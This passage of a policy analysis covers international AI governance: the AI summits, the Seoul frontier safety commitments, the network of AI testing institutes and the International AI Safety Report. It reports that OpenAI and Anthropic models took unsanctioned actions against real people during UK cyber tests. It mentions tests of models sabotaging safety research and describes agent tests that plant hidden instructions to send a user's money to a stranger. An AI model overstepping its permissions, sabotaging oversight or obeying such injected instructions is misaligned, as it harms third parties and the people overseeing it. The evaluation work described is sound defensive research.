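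The summits look strongest on legitimacy. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park among its endorsers, along with 61 others. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reports that two more had signed up by 24 February. But endorsement required very little, since the signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines. The list is therefore better evidence that governments want to be associated with the summits than that they will act on them.

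### A promise that companies made in Seoul

The most concrete product of the first two summits was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen developers promised the British and South Korean governments that they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, contains the text and the developers' names. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

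Each company agreed to do roughly the following:

1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check how close the model is to them.
3. Explain how it will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, this means not developing or releasing the model at all.
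5. Publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The company would then need a test for that ability, a safeguard such as refusing the relevant requests, and a rule for what happens if the safeguard fails. The companies chose their own thresholds, although under the text they are meant to seek advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments.

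The deadline seems to have worked for most of the sixteen companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit. In March 2025, METR's running list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included at least seven of the other thirteen: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. All of these except Naver published in the first ten days of February, just before the Paris summit. More companies had since joined, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 organisations in all.

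The summit gave these companies a deadline, as the nuclear summits had done for ministries and reactor operators. Some of the companies might have written a framework anyway, because the European Union was preparing rules for the same models, but those rules cannot explain why six companies published within ten days of one another.

Nobody had the job of checking the frameworks, and the commitments contain no penalty. They do require that somebody be able to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. Companies may share confidential details with their home governments, which might then know more than the public does. The British government's AI institute, UK AISI, organised a conference on how companies could meet the commitments and asked what help they needed. METR collected and compared the companies' frameworks. UK AISI or METR might notice that a framework was missing, but they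 could not make a company follow the one it had written.

There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. Publishing a document is easier than giving outsiders access to an unreleased product, so Seoul's better result may partly reflect an easier request.

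The companies' deadline fell at the French summit, but the French hosts did little with the result. The Paris statement mentioned the earlier commitments in half a sentence and included no request for a report on them. India then announced new ones, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both commitments are useful, and better testing makes models safer for people who do not speak English. But neither follows up on the thresholds or the promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous.

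Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the same risks, told Nolan that delegates had discussed concerns from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not reflect these concerns.

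The Seoul commitments have lasted better outside the summits. Velasco and colleagues noted that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on them. The Hiroshima AI Process similarly outlasted changes in the G7's interests because the OECD took over a small recurring task. The summits had no office that could take on such a task. A later host could still easily follow up on the commitments by asking the companies for an update, because they promised to explain any change of approach publicly.

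### Was safety lost or was the subject too narrow?

One explanation for the change is that only the host had any control over the agenda. Velasco and colleagues observed before the Paris summit that each meeting's focus had largely followed its host's national priorities. Britain had an institute that tested advanced AI, France had start-ups and investors to promote, and India had a large population that had so far gained little from the technology. No committee, treaty or office prevented a new host from changing the priorities. The London Process had similarly shifted from rules for governments towards economic growth and digital inclusion.

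A summit may keep more of its predecessor's work when its co-host is the previous host rather than the next one. Britain, the previous host, co-hosted the Seoul summit, which kept the most from its predecessor. France co-hosted the next summit with India, which was already looking ahead to its own. A previous host has an interest in its unfinished work, while a future host is more likely to use the meeting to prepare for its own summit. These two cases suggest that the choice of co-host matters, but they can't establish it.

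The change of government in the United States in January 2025 is a rival explanation. Vance spoke in Paris three weeks after the new administration took office, and the United States would probably have resisted new safety obligations whoever hosted. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. A stronger agenda rule could have kept the thresholds on the programme, but the United States, where most leading developers are based, might still not have agreed to them.

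The more favourable reading is that later summits corrected the first one's overly narrow focus. Brookings links the shift towards spreading the technology to the wishes of much of the world, where people fear that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will exclude them. The Swiss ministries thought industrial countries had dominated all three summits before New Delhi. A government whose citizens have little access to computing power has less reason to send a minister to a meeting about models that only a few foreign companies can build.

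The figures support this, though less strongly than they seem to. Three African countries took part at Bletchley Park, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But Britain chose its guests, so the short list in 2023 doesn't show how many countries were interested. Of the 61 countries that were new in New Delhi, 21 are EU members that the Union had already represented at Bletchley Park. That leaves 40 real additions, which is still more than the whole original group.

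The two readings describe the same events but differ on whether the wider agenda had to replace the narrow one. The early texts suggest it didn't. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all endorsed both the Bletchley declaration, with its warnings of catastrophe, and the Seoul statement, with its plan for thresholds. In Seoul they also got sections on skills, access and development. If poorer countries had objected to the work on severe risks, these five would have been the most likely to say so.

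The New Delhi declaration also left out the subjects on which a wide group would have found it hardest to agree. Nolan points out that it calls for fair access to AI but does not address the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few countries and companies. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's computing infrastructure for AI, and both could endorse a text that did not call for either to share any of it. The wider agenda thus gave more governments a place at the summit, but they had not yet gained much of what they wanted from it.

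### The Oxford Martin proposal

A month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed a structure that would have kept both subjects, in a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. The 30 contributors included researchers at Chinese institutes and at Google DeepMind, and not all of them agreed with every recommendation. Organisers of the earlier summits took part in a workshop for the memo.

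The main idea was to split each summit into two tracks. The first, on the governance of advanced AI, would have as members governments that met published criteria, such as having leading developers or many experts in the country. The largest AI companies could attend as observers. The memo suggests fifteen countries and the EU as members, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The second track, on AI in the public interest, would be open to many more countries.

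A committee of the first track's members would write an agenda for several years and update it with expert advice, so that a subject such as thresholds for severe risk could not disappear when the host changed. The host would choose the second track's subjects, and could promote its own industry or address its region's needs without displacing anything on the first track's agenda.

A small semi-permanent team would stay from one summit to the next, keep the records and support the host's own staff. Successive hosts would coordinate in a troika, as in the G20. First-track members would choose hosts two years in advance by voting on bids, and the summit would rotate between regions. It would remain annual, and officials and ministers would meet in between to check whether governments and companies had kept their promises.

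The memo describes political will as a bigger problem than the choice of structure. Leaders had put effort into the first summits because each host could shape the meeting around its own interests, and an agenda written by a committee might make hosting less attractive. The memo therefore looks for enough structure to be useful "without undermining the very political will that underpins it". It supports a small team that could grow later, rather than a full secretariat, and leaves hosts with final authority over what their summit produces.

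Giving the host final authority weakens the plan considerably, because a host could let the committee discuss thresholds all year and still leave them out of the declaration. Without that concession, though, fewer governments might offer to host. The proposal could not have made an unwilling host act, but it would have made it harder for a subject to disappear unnoticed, because a committee and a team with files would have been there to ask about it.

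It would also have created a new dispute over membership. The memo's list of fifteen countries omits Switzerland, which had taken part at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and only first-track members could bid to host. The memo also favoured neutral venues, so that rival powers would attend. Strictly applied, its criteria would have ruled out Switzerland, the most obviously neutral country in the series, which had wanted to host since the first summit.

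### How Geneva got the fifth summit

At Bletchley Park and again in Paris, Switzerland's communications minister, Albert Rösti, had expressed interest in hosting a summit. There was no formal way to apply. In June 2025, the Swiss ministries told the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, that an informal process had developed, with "a kind of troika" among the hosts. The Council announced its intention the same month in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), two years before the meeting.

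For several months the plan was less secure than the announcement suggested. The ministries expected the summit to cost about 5 million francs and had 3.4 million in money, staff and services. They told the government that there would be no Swiss summit if they could not find the rest by the end of 2025. They collected pledges of 2.5 million, some only verbal at first, from cantons, companies, foundations and universities. They also needed India's formal agreement, which the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, obtained in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, during the Indian summit.

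The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million francs. The Swiss ministries estimated that Britain spent about 43 million francs on the Bletchley Park summit. France spent 13 million euros on the Paris summit, excluding security. Future hosts are easier to find if small countries can afford the summit. To keep costs down, the ministries had proposed a meeting of ministers instead of heads of government, whose security, protocol and hospitality would have added several million francs. They also wanted to hold the summit alongside a yearly AI conference that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, organises in Geneva.

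The saving also reduces the attention a summit receives. The ministries acknowledged that the summits at Bletchley Park and Paris, with leaders present, had attracted far more interest than the one in Seoul. Velasco and colleagues thought that such visibility helped negotiators get commitments from governments and companies. But the companies made their safety commitments in Seoul, at the least conspicuous of the four summits, so a modest meeting can still produce something specific if the hosts ask for it.

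The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair it and host the next one in 2028. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the European particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate and has overall responsibility for coordination. The communications ministry leads the preparations with the foreign and economic ministries.

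| Feature | Oxford Martin proposal | Geneva, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small team kept across several summits | Swiss officials and a Swiss delegate |
| Link between hosts | Formal troika | Informal troika; next host as co-chair |
| Choice of host | Leading AI countries vote on bids two years ahead | Switzerland volunteered two years ahead; India agreed 16 months ahead |
| Agenda on advanced AI | Committee with a plan for several years | Swiss government |
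| Wider agenda | Host | Swiss government |
| Between summits | Meetings of officials and ministers | Preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society |

The series has thus adopted the parts of the proposal that help it continue, but not those that would protect its subject. With hosts named through 2028, it is in a much better position than the cyberspace conferences were after their meeting in New Delhi. The troika also seems to be more than a formality. Parmelin visited India again in October 2026 and called it a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). But the Swiss government has not announced an office for the series, so after June 2027 the files and experience will remain with officials in Bern unless the Emirates' staff learn enough as co-chairs.

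### What Geneva will discuss

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety is therefore back in the official language, but safe use is a broader and milder subject than the frontier risks of 2023, since it could cover anything from a hospital's diagnostic software to a bank's chatbot. Neither priority refers to the Seoul commitments or to thresholds for severe risk. The hosts could still add these, since *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes the framework as deliberately open to new developments.

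Switzerland also has national aims, like every host before it. At a preparatory event in Bern in September 2026, Rösti said the most important was to show that the country offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Its ministries also want to strengthen Geneva as a home for international organisations. They worry that the UN is moving digital policy to New York and that other countries, particularly in the Gulf, are trying to attract such organisations. One of those Gulf states will host the 2028 summit. Sponsors are covering part of the Geneva summit's cost, but the Swiss government has said they will have no influence on its agenda or political results.

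A newer UN process makes the choice of subject for the Swiss summit more pressing. In July 2026 several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Rösti said there that participation by all countries, including developing ones, would be one of the questions for Switzerland's own summit. But the UN already brings together about twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration, without having to find a new host government. Velasco and colleagues had argued that the summits were worth keeping because no other forum was devoted to the most capable AI systems. If the Swiss summit concentrates on inclusion and leaves those systems aside, governments with few AI specialists may reasonably ask why they should prepare for both meetings.

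## The network of AI safety institutes

Ten government offices that test the most capable AI systems have worked together outside the summits since November 2024. Their group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten have stayed through a change of government in Washington, the new name and a new coordinator, although their shared work has narrowed from the safety of advanced AI to ways of measuring it.

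### Ten offices without a treaty

Each member pays for its own office and decides what that office may do. The EU's AI Office enforces a law on general-purpose models, while the British and American offices rely on voluntary agreements with developers. No treaty obliges a member to join a test or adopt a method. A government that dislikes one project can skip it without leaving the network, as members of the Clean Energy Ministerial can.

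The members meet, test models together and write guidance on testing. They need the guidance because small choices in how a test is run can change the result. Suppose Canada's office finds that a model completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and Japan's finds 60 per cent. Japan's office may have given the model more time, worded the tasks more clearly or allowed more attempts. If the two had agreed on these choices beforehand, each could rely on the other's results instead of repeating the work.

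### From San Francisco to Seoul

The plan for a network came from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the leaders also signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the statement but have no seats of their own in the network, which Kenya joined later. The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The meeting covered the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of large models, and risk assessment for advanced systems.

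The members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, where they agreed on the new name. Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex instead emphasized the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

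UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state in advance what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. They left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Risk assessment had been one of the three subjects in San Francisco.

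The first full guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test models with existing sets of questions and use software, often another language model, to grade the answers. It advises them to check whether a model might have seen the questions in training, to adjust prompts until the model shows what it can do, and to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

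The guidance does not cover several kinds of test that matter for severe risks:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it is able to do
- studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the members may cover these topics later and that agents are next. Three institutes also published essays on the open questions. Singapore's discusses how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, and France's discusses how to choose tests when money and time are short. Canada's argues for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

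Testing is the only one of the three subjects in San Francisco that clearly has a place in the network's recent work. But the change does not look like the agenda drift at the summits, because the members announced the new focus together after a meeting.

### The British institute under two parties

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had started with £100 million. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and a technical team of more than 30 by May.

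Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute has since worked on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child abuse. It has also continued to work on AI safety. In April 2026 it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and it runs a £27 million fund, partly financed by partners, for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals.

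Adam Beaumont was interim director of UK AISI by the time of the San Diego meeting. The institute's budget is now about $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with its American counterpart in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Companies continue to work with the institute, which reports a research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their agreements with the British government.

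The institute's own testing has also gone wrong. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute disclosed in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and that it had changed its procedures as a result. The network's guidance, announced twelve days earlier, did not cover how to set up secure environments for testing agents, leaving that to other publications. If the first institute to run into this problem tells the other nine, they can avoid repeating it.

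### The American centre under three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

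The new mandate changed less than this suggests. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates rival countries' AI systems and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. An advocacy group quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* thought the core mission had continued and that this reflected support from both parties.

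In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had begun to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The centre's current NIST page, of the same name, lists all six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

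2026 was a turbulent year for the centre, though its list of tasks alone would suggest it was very stable. On 2 June, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later, officials reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again as far as possible, and praised the centre for exposing security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

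The centre also lost two directors. The government dismissed the first within days of hiring them in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that findings could be toned down to please the industry, while others think closer contact might bring the centre more money.

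| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Founded under | Conservatives, 2023 | Democrats, 2023 |
| Name | Safety became Security in February 2025 | Two new names, in June 2025 and autumn 2026 |
| Budget | £100 million to start its forerunner; now about $80 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024; $10 million a year now |
| Staff | More than 30 researchers by May 2024 | Small, with recent departures |
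| Leadership | Interim director in December 2025 | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Mandate | More on crime and security; loss of control remains | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; rivals' systems; standards |

ABC News writes that the American centre has stopped publishing its research, but NIST has since released assessments of three Chinese models and draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users, with comments due by February 2027. If the pause in publishing now applies mainly to American models, the public has lost the results most awkward for the government and American companies.

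Britain and the United States carried out one of the three assessments together. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so real targets might be harder, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, so their cooperation has continued under a very different American government.

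### A joint test in ten languages

The network's joint exercises involve more members. American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first for the San Francisco meeting, on a model from Meta. The second took in every member except the United States. It examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe it in detail. The exercise went through these steps:

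1. The institutes chose 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.
2. They translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced over 6,000 new prompts.
3. Singapore put the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.
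4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
5. People at the institutes checked those judgments in the languages they knew.

Two of the measures are simple fractions:

acceptability rate = acceptable answers ÷ all answers

discrepancy rate = answers on which the human and the judging model disagree ÷ answers they both judged

Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but scored within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result in every language. The models were worst at resisting attempts to trick them and best at refusing to help with intellectual property violations. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

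The differences between languages are less certain than the overall pattern. Three of the five categories had only 100 prompts. If the true acceptability rate were 80 per cent, chance alone could move the result a good deal:

95% range = 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.72 to 0.88

The results also came from a single run in each language, with few human reviewers. Part of the gap with English may come from clumsy translation. Some prompts kept English names, for instance, so they didn't test the other language alone.

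The institutes learned more from the exercise about their methods than about the two models. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. Reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and the institutes had to add a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label. Refusals were hard to count because, in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided a direct no, which would be impolite in those cultures. The judging model was useful for a first pass, but people still had to check answers that mixed safe and harmful material.

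### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States was again absent from the list of participants in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

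The Singapore part had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in nine languages. Some asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to ignore that instruction. It failed if it refused the whole task, because an agent that refuses everything is not useful, even if it is safe.

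Testing AI agents gave the institutes new things to disagree about. They had to decide how much of a tool's code to translate, and chose to follow normal programming practice in each language. Some of the original tests used a language model to imitate the tools, but its replies varied from run to run, so the institutes wrote tools with fixed replies by hand. They also used two models as judges this time. Their main discrepancy rate compared only pass and fail, so a human and a model counted as agreeing even if the human's verdict was a partly completed fraud and the model's was a completed one.

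South Korea and Singapore later tested AI agents for data leaks in a bilateral exercise. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that leaks often happened because an agent misunderstood the context or invented details, and that human and model judges again differed. Such disagreement has now appeared in at least two rounds of testing, which is a good reason for the network's guidance to require human checks.

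### Why the network has lasted

One explanation is that any government can use good measurements, whatever it thinks of AI regulation. A ministry that wants to buy an AI system needs to know whether it works, and an intelligence agency wants to know what a rival's model can do. The American record supports this explanation. In February 2026, five weeks after Trump's order to leave 66 international bodies, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the American centre as the network's founder. It said the centre would use the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

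The claim that measurement attracts little political attack is harder to defend. The White House restricted the American centre's reports because their content mattered. A test can reveal a weakness that an enemy could use, or it can embarrass a company that the government wants to promote. Governments that agree measurement is valuable may still fight over who controls the results.

A competing explanation is that the network survived by giving up the word "safety" and part of its purpose. This fits the timing of American participation. The United States did not take part in the second and third exercises, when the network still had its old name. It then hosted the San Diego meeting at which the name changed, and the guidance of July 2026 builds on a draft by NIST. The American government may well have found a network for measurement easier to support than one for safety.

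The other nine members had kept working under the old name through most of 2025, so removing "safety" from the network's name at most preserved American participation. The American centre had dropped the word from its own name a year before the White House restricted its reports, so the change did not protect it. Australia, Canada and Singapore still call their offices AI safety institutes, and Britain's institute continued to study loss of control after changing its name.

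The narrower guidance also has two possible explanations. The members may have avoided tests of safeguards and of models' tendencies because these sounded too much like safety, or they may have started with automated tests because new evaluators usually run those first. The American centre's draft on how much models help their users supports the second explanation, because it covers a subject the network left out.

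The network's loose structure probably explains more of its survival than either account implies. The United States could miss two exercises without resigning, and nobody had to replace its funding because each member pays for its own staff. The drawback is that a member can be absent from most of the work and still count as one of the ten members.

Records of the San Diego talks could help separate the two explanations by showing who proposed the new name and whether the United States made it a condition of staying. If all ten members endorse methods for testing safeguards and harmful tendencies in the next guidance, the network's purpose has survived the change of name. If those subjects appear only in agreements between pairs of institutes, such as the one Britain and Australia made in May 2026, the network has dropped them to keep all its members. The hardest test would be whether the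 United States consents to publishing a joint report on serious flaws in a leading American model.

### A coordinator that is also a member

Britain both coordinates the network and takes part in it, so the same institute helps set priorities and has its own work to promote. The July guidance recommends looking at Inspect, the British institute's testing software, though it also names Singapore's Moonshot. Britain's influence resembles a summit host's power over the agenda but is weaker, because Britain cannot make the other members use anything. Having a member coordinate is cheaper than running a small hosted secretariat like the Basel Committee's, and it gives the job to people who run tests themselves.

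The handover to Britain came at a good time. If the American centre had been coordinating in 2026, the network would have depended on an office that lost two directors and came under new restrictions on what it could publish. The members met in Seoul and finished their guidance in July, the month Fall resigned. But the network now depends more on Britain, and a future British government could cut the institute's budget or give it other work. UK AISI describes its coordinating role as one for 2026. The more files and contacts stay in London, the harder it will be for another member to take over.

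### China and India outside

Neither China nor India was among the ten members in July 2026, although both had endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. The members have still tested models in Mandarin, Cantonese, Hindi and Telugu, because some of their staff speak those languages. They have also tested Chinese models, many of which anyone can download.

Access is a bigger problem. Britain and the United States examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released it for download, and the way the company hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests. A Chinese institute inside the network might have helped them do more. It would also learn earlier which safeguards the other members consider weak, and could tell Chinese developers before a model came out.

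The case against admitting China is that members would share less with one another. Canada's essay on withholding dangerous details assumes that some information should stay within a trusted group, and the United States says openly that it wants the network to counter authoritarian influence. China could hardly join on those terms. India raises few of the security concerns that keep China out, and it hosted the summit at which the network planned to hold its February 2026 meeting. If India stays outside, the largest group of potential AI users in any democracy will have no government office representing them when the members decide how to test agents.

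## International scientific reports on AI

Officials who want to know what advanced AI can do have to weigh the institutes' test results against a large and often contradictory body of other research. Two bodies now review that research for governments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decisions on its text. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it. The United States backed the first edition of the report but not the second, and voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Both bodies published anyway, because neither needs governments to approve its text.

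### What governments can change in the Safety Report

As host of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the report and put the secretariat in its own AI institute. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which give the chair final authority over the report's scope, writers and wording. The government said at the time that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its principles, but it left out the step in which governments approve a summary line by line.

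Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley Park can each nominate one member, and so can the UN, the EU and the OECD. Suppose one of these nominees thinks a passage exaggerates the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Under the 2024 rules, the dispute would go like this:

1. The nominee objects when the panel discusses the draft, and the secretariat collects the comments.
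2. The chair and the secretariat look for a version that the whole panel can accept.
3. If they fail, the chair decides.
4. The panel sees a near-final text, and a nominee who still disagrees can have that view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

At the IPCC, the same objection could delay the summary for everyone. Britain wrote these rules for the first report only, but the second edition kept the principle. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the nominees "provided technical feedback only" and the writers had full discretion over the content.

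More than 30 people wrote that edition, led by Bengio and the lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Subject specialists reviewed the early chapters. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on the combined draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

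No government or company had a veto over the content of the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) goes too far in describing that edition as free of any government or industry influence. A reviewer who persuades a writer to change a sentence has influenced the report, and the officials who organised the review worked for one of the governments.

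### Two editions and two updates

An interim version came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The rules required a second version by the end of that year. It appeared on 29 January 2025, a month late but in time for the Paris summit.

The team then decided that one report a year was not enough. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, explains that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. The team therefore began publishing short "Key Updates" between editions. The first came out in October 2025, according to Mila's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second, on technical safeguards, followed in November. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says the updates are meant to keep decision-makers informed until the next full edition. That edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the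 New Delhi summit, and brought the total to five publications in 21 months.

The second edition is narrower than the first, concentrating on risks from the most capable systems and dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio's foreword explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN panel. The team consulted widely, but the 2024 rules had left the choice of scope to the chair. This made it easy to adjust the report to a new body within months, but a government that cared most about bias or copyright could not vote to keep those topics in.

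### Who backs the report and who pays

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel's members still listed a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce among the nominees in July 2025. The February 2026 edition names 29 of the same 30 countries, all but the United States. Bengio said the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were pulling back from international work, as they had from 66 other bodies that January.

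China, India, Saudi Arabia and the rest continued to back the report, which is a good result given that several of them compete in the subject it covers. But to back it, a government only has to nominate someone, and according to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

The money is harder to trace, but the 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the British institute and five at Mila. Britain has promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". According to the UK government, the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, said when the first edition came out that the work must continue in the long term. A year later, the second edition still belonged to the British Crown and listed a contact address at a British ministry.

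Britain's promise has no end date, which protects the staff between editions. But it includes no budget and commits nobody to a third edition, and Britain confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025 when it made the promise. A third edition therefore depends more on British goodwill than on a secured mandate or fund. That goodwill did survive the change of government in 2024.

### How the UN chose its panel

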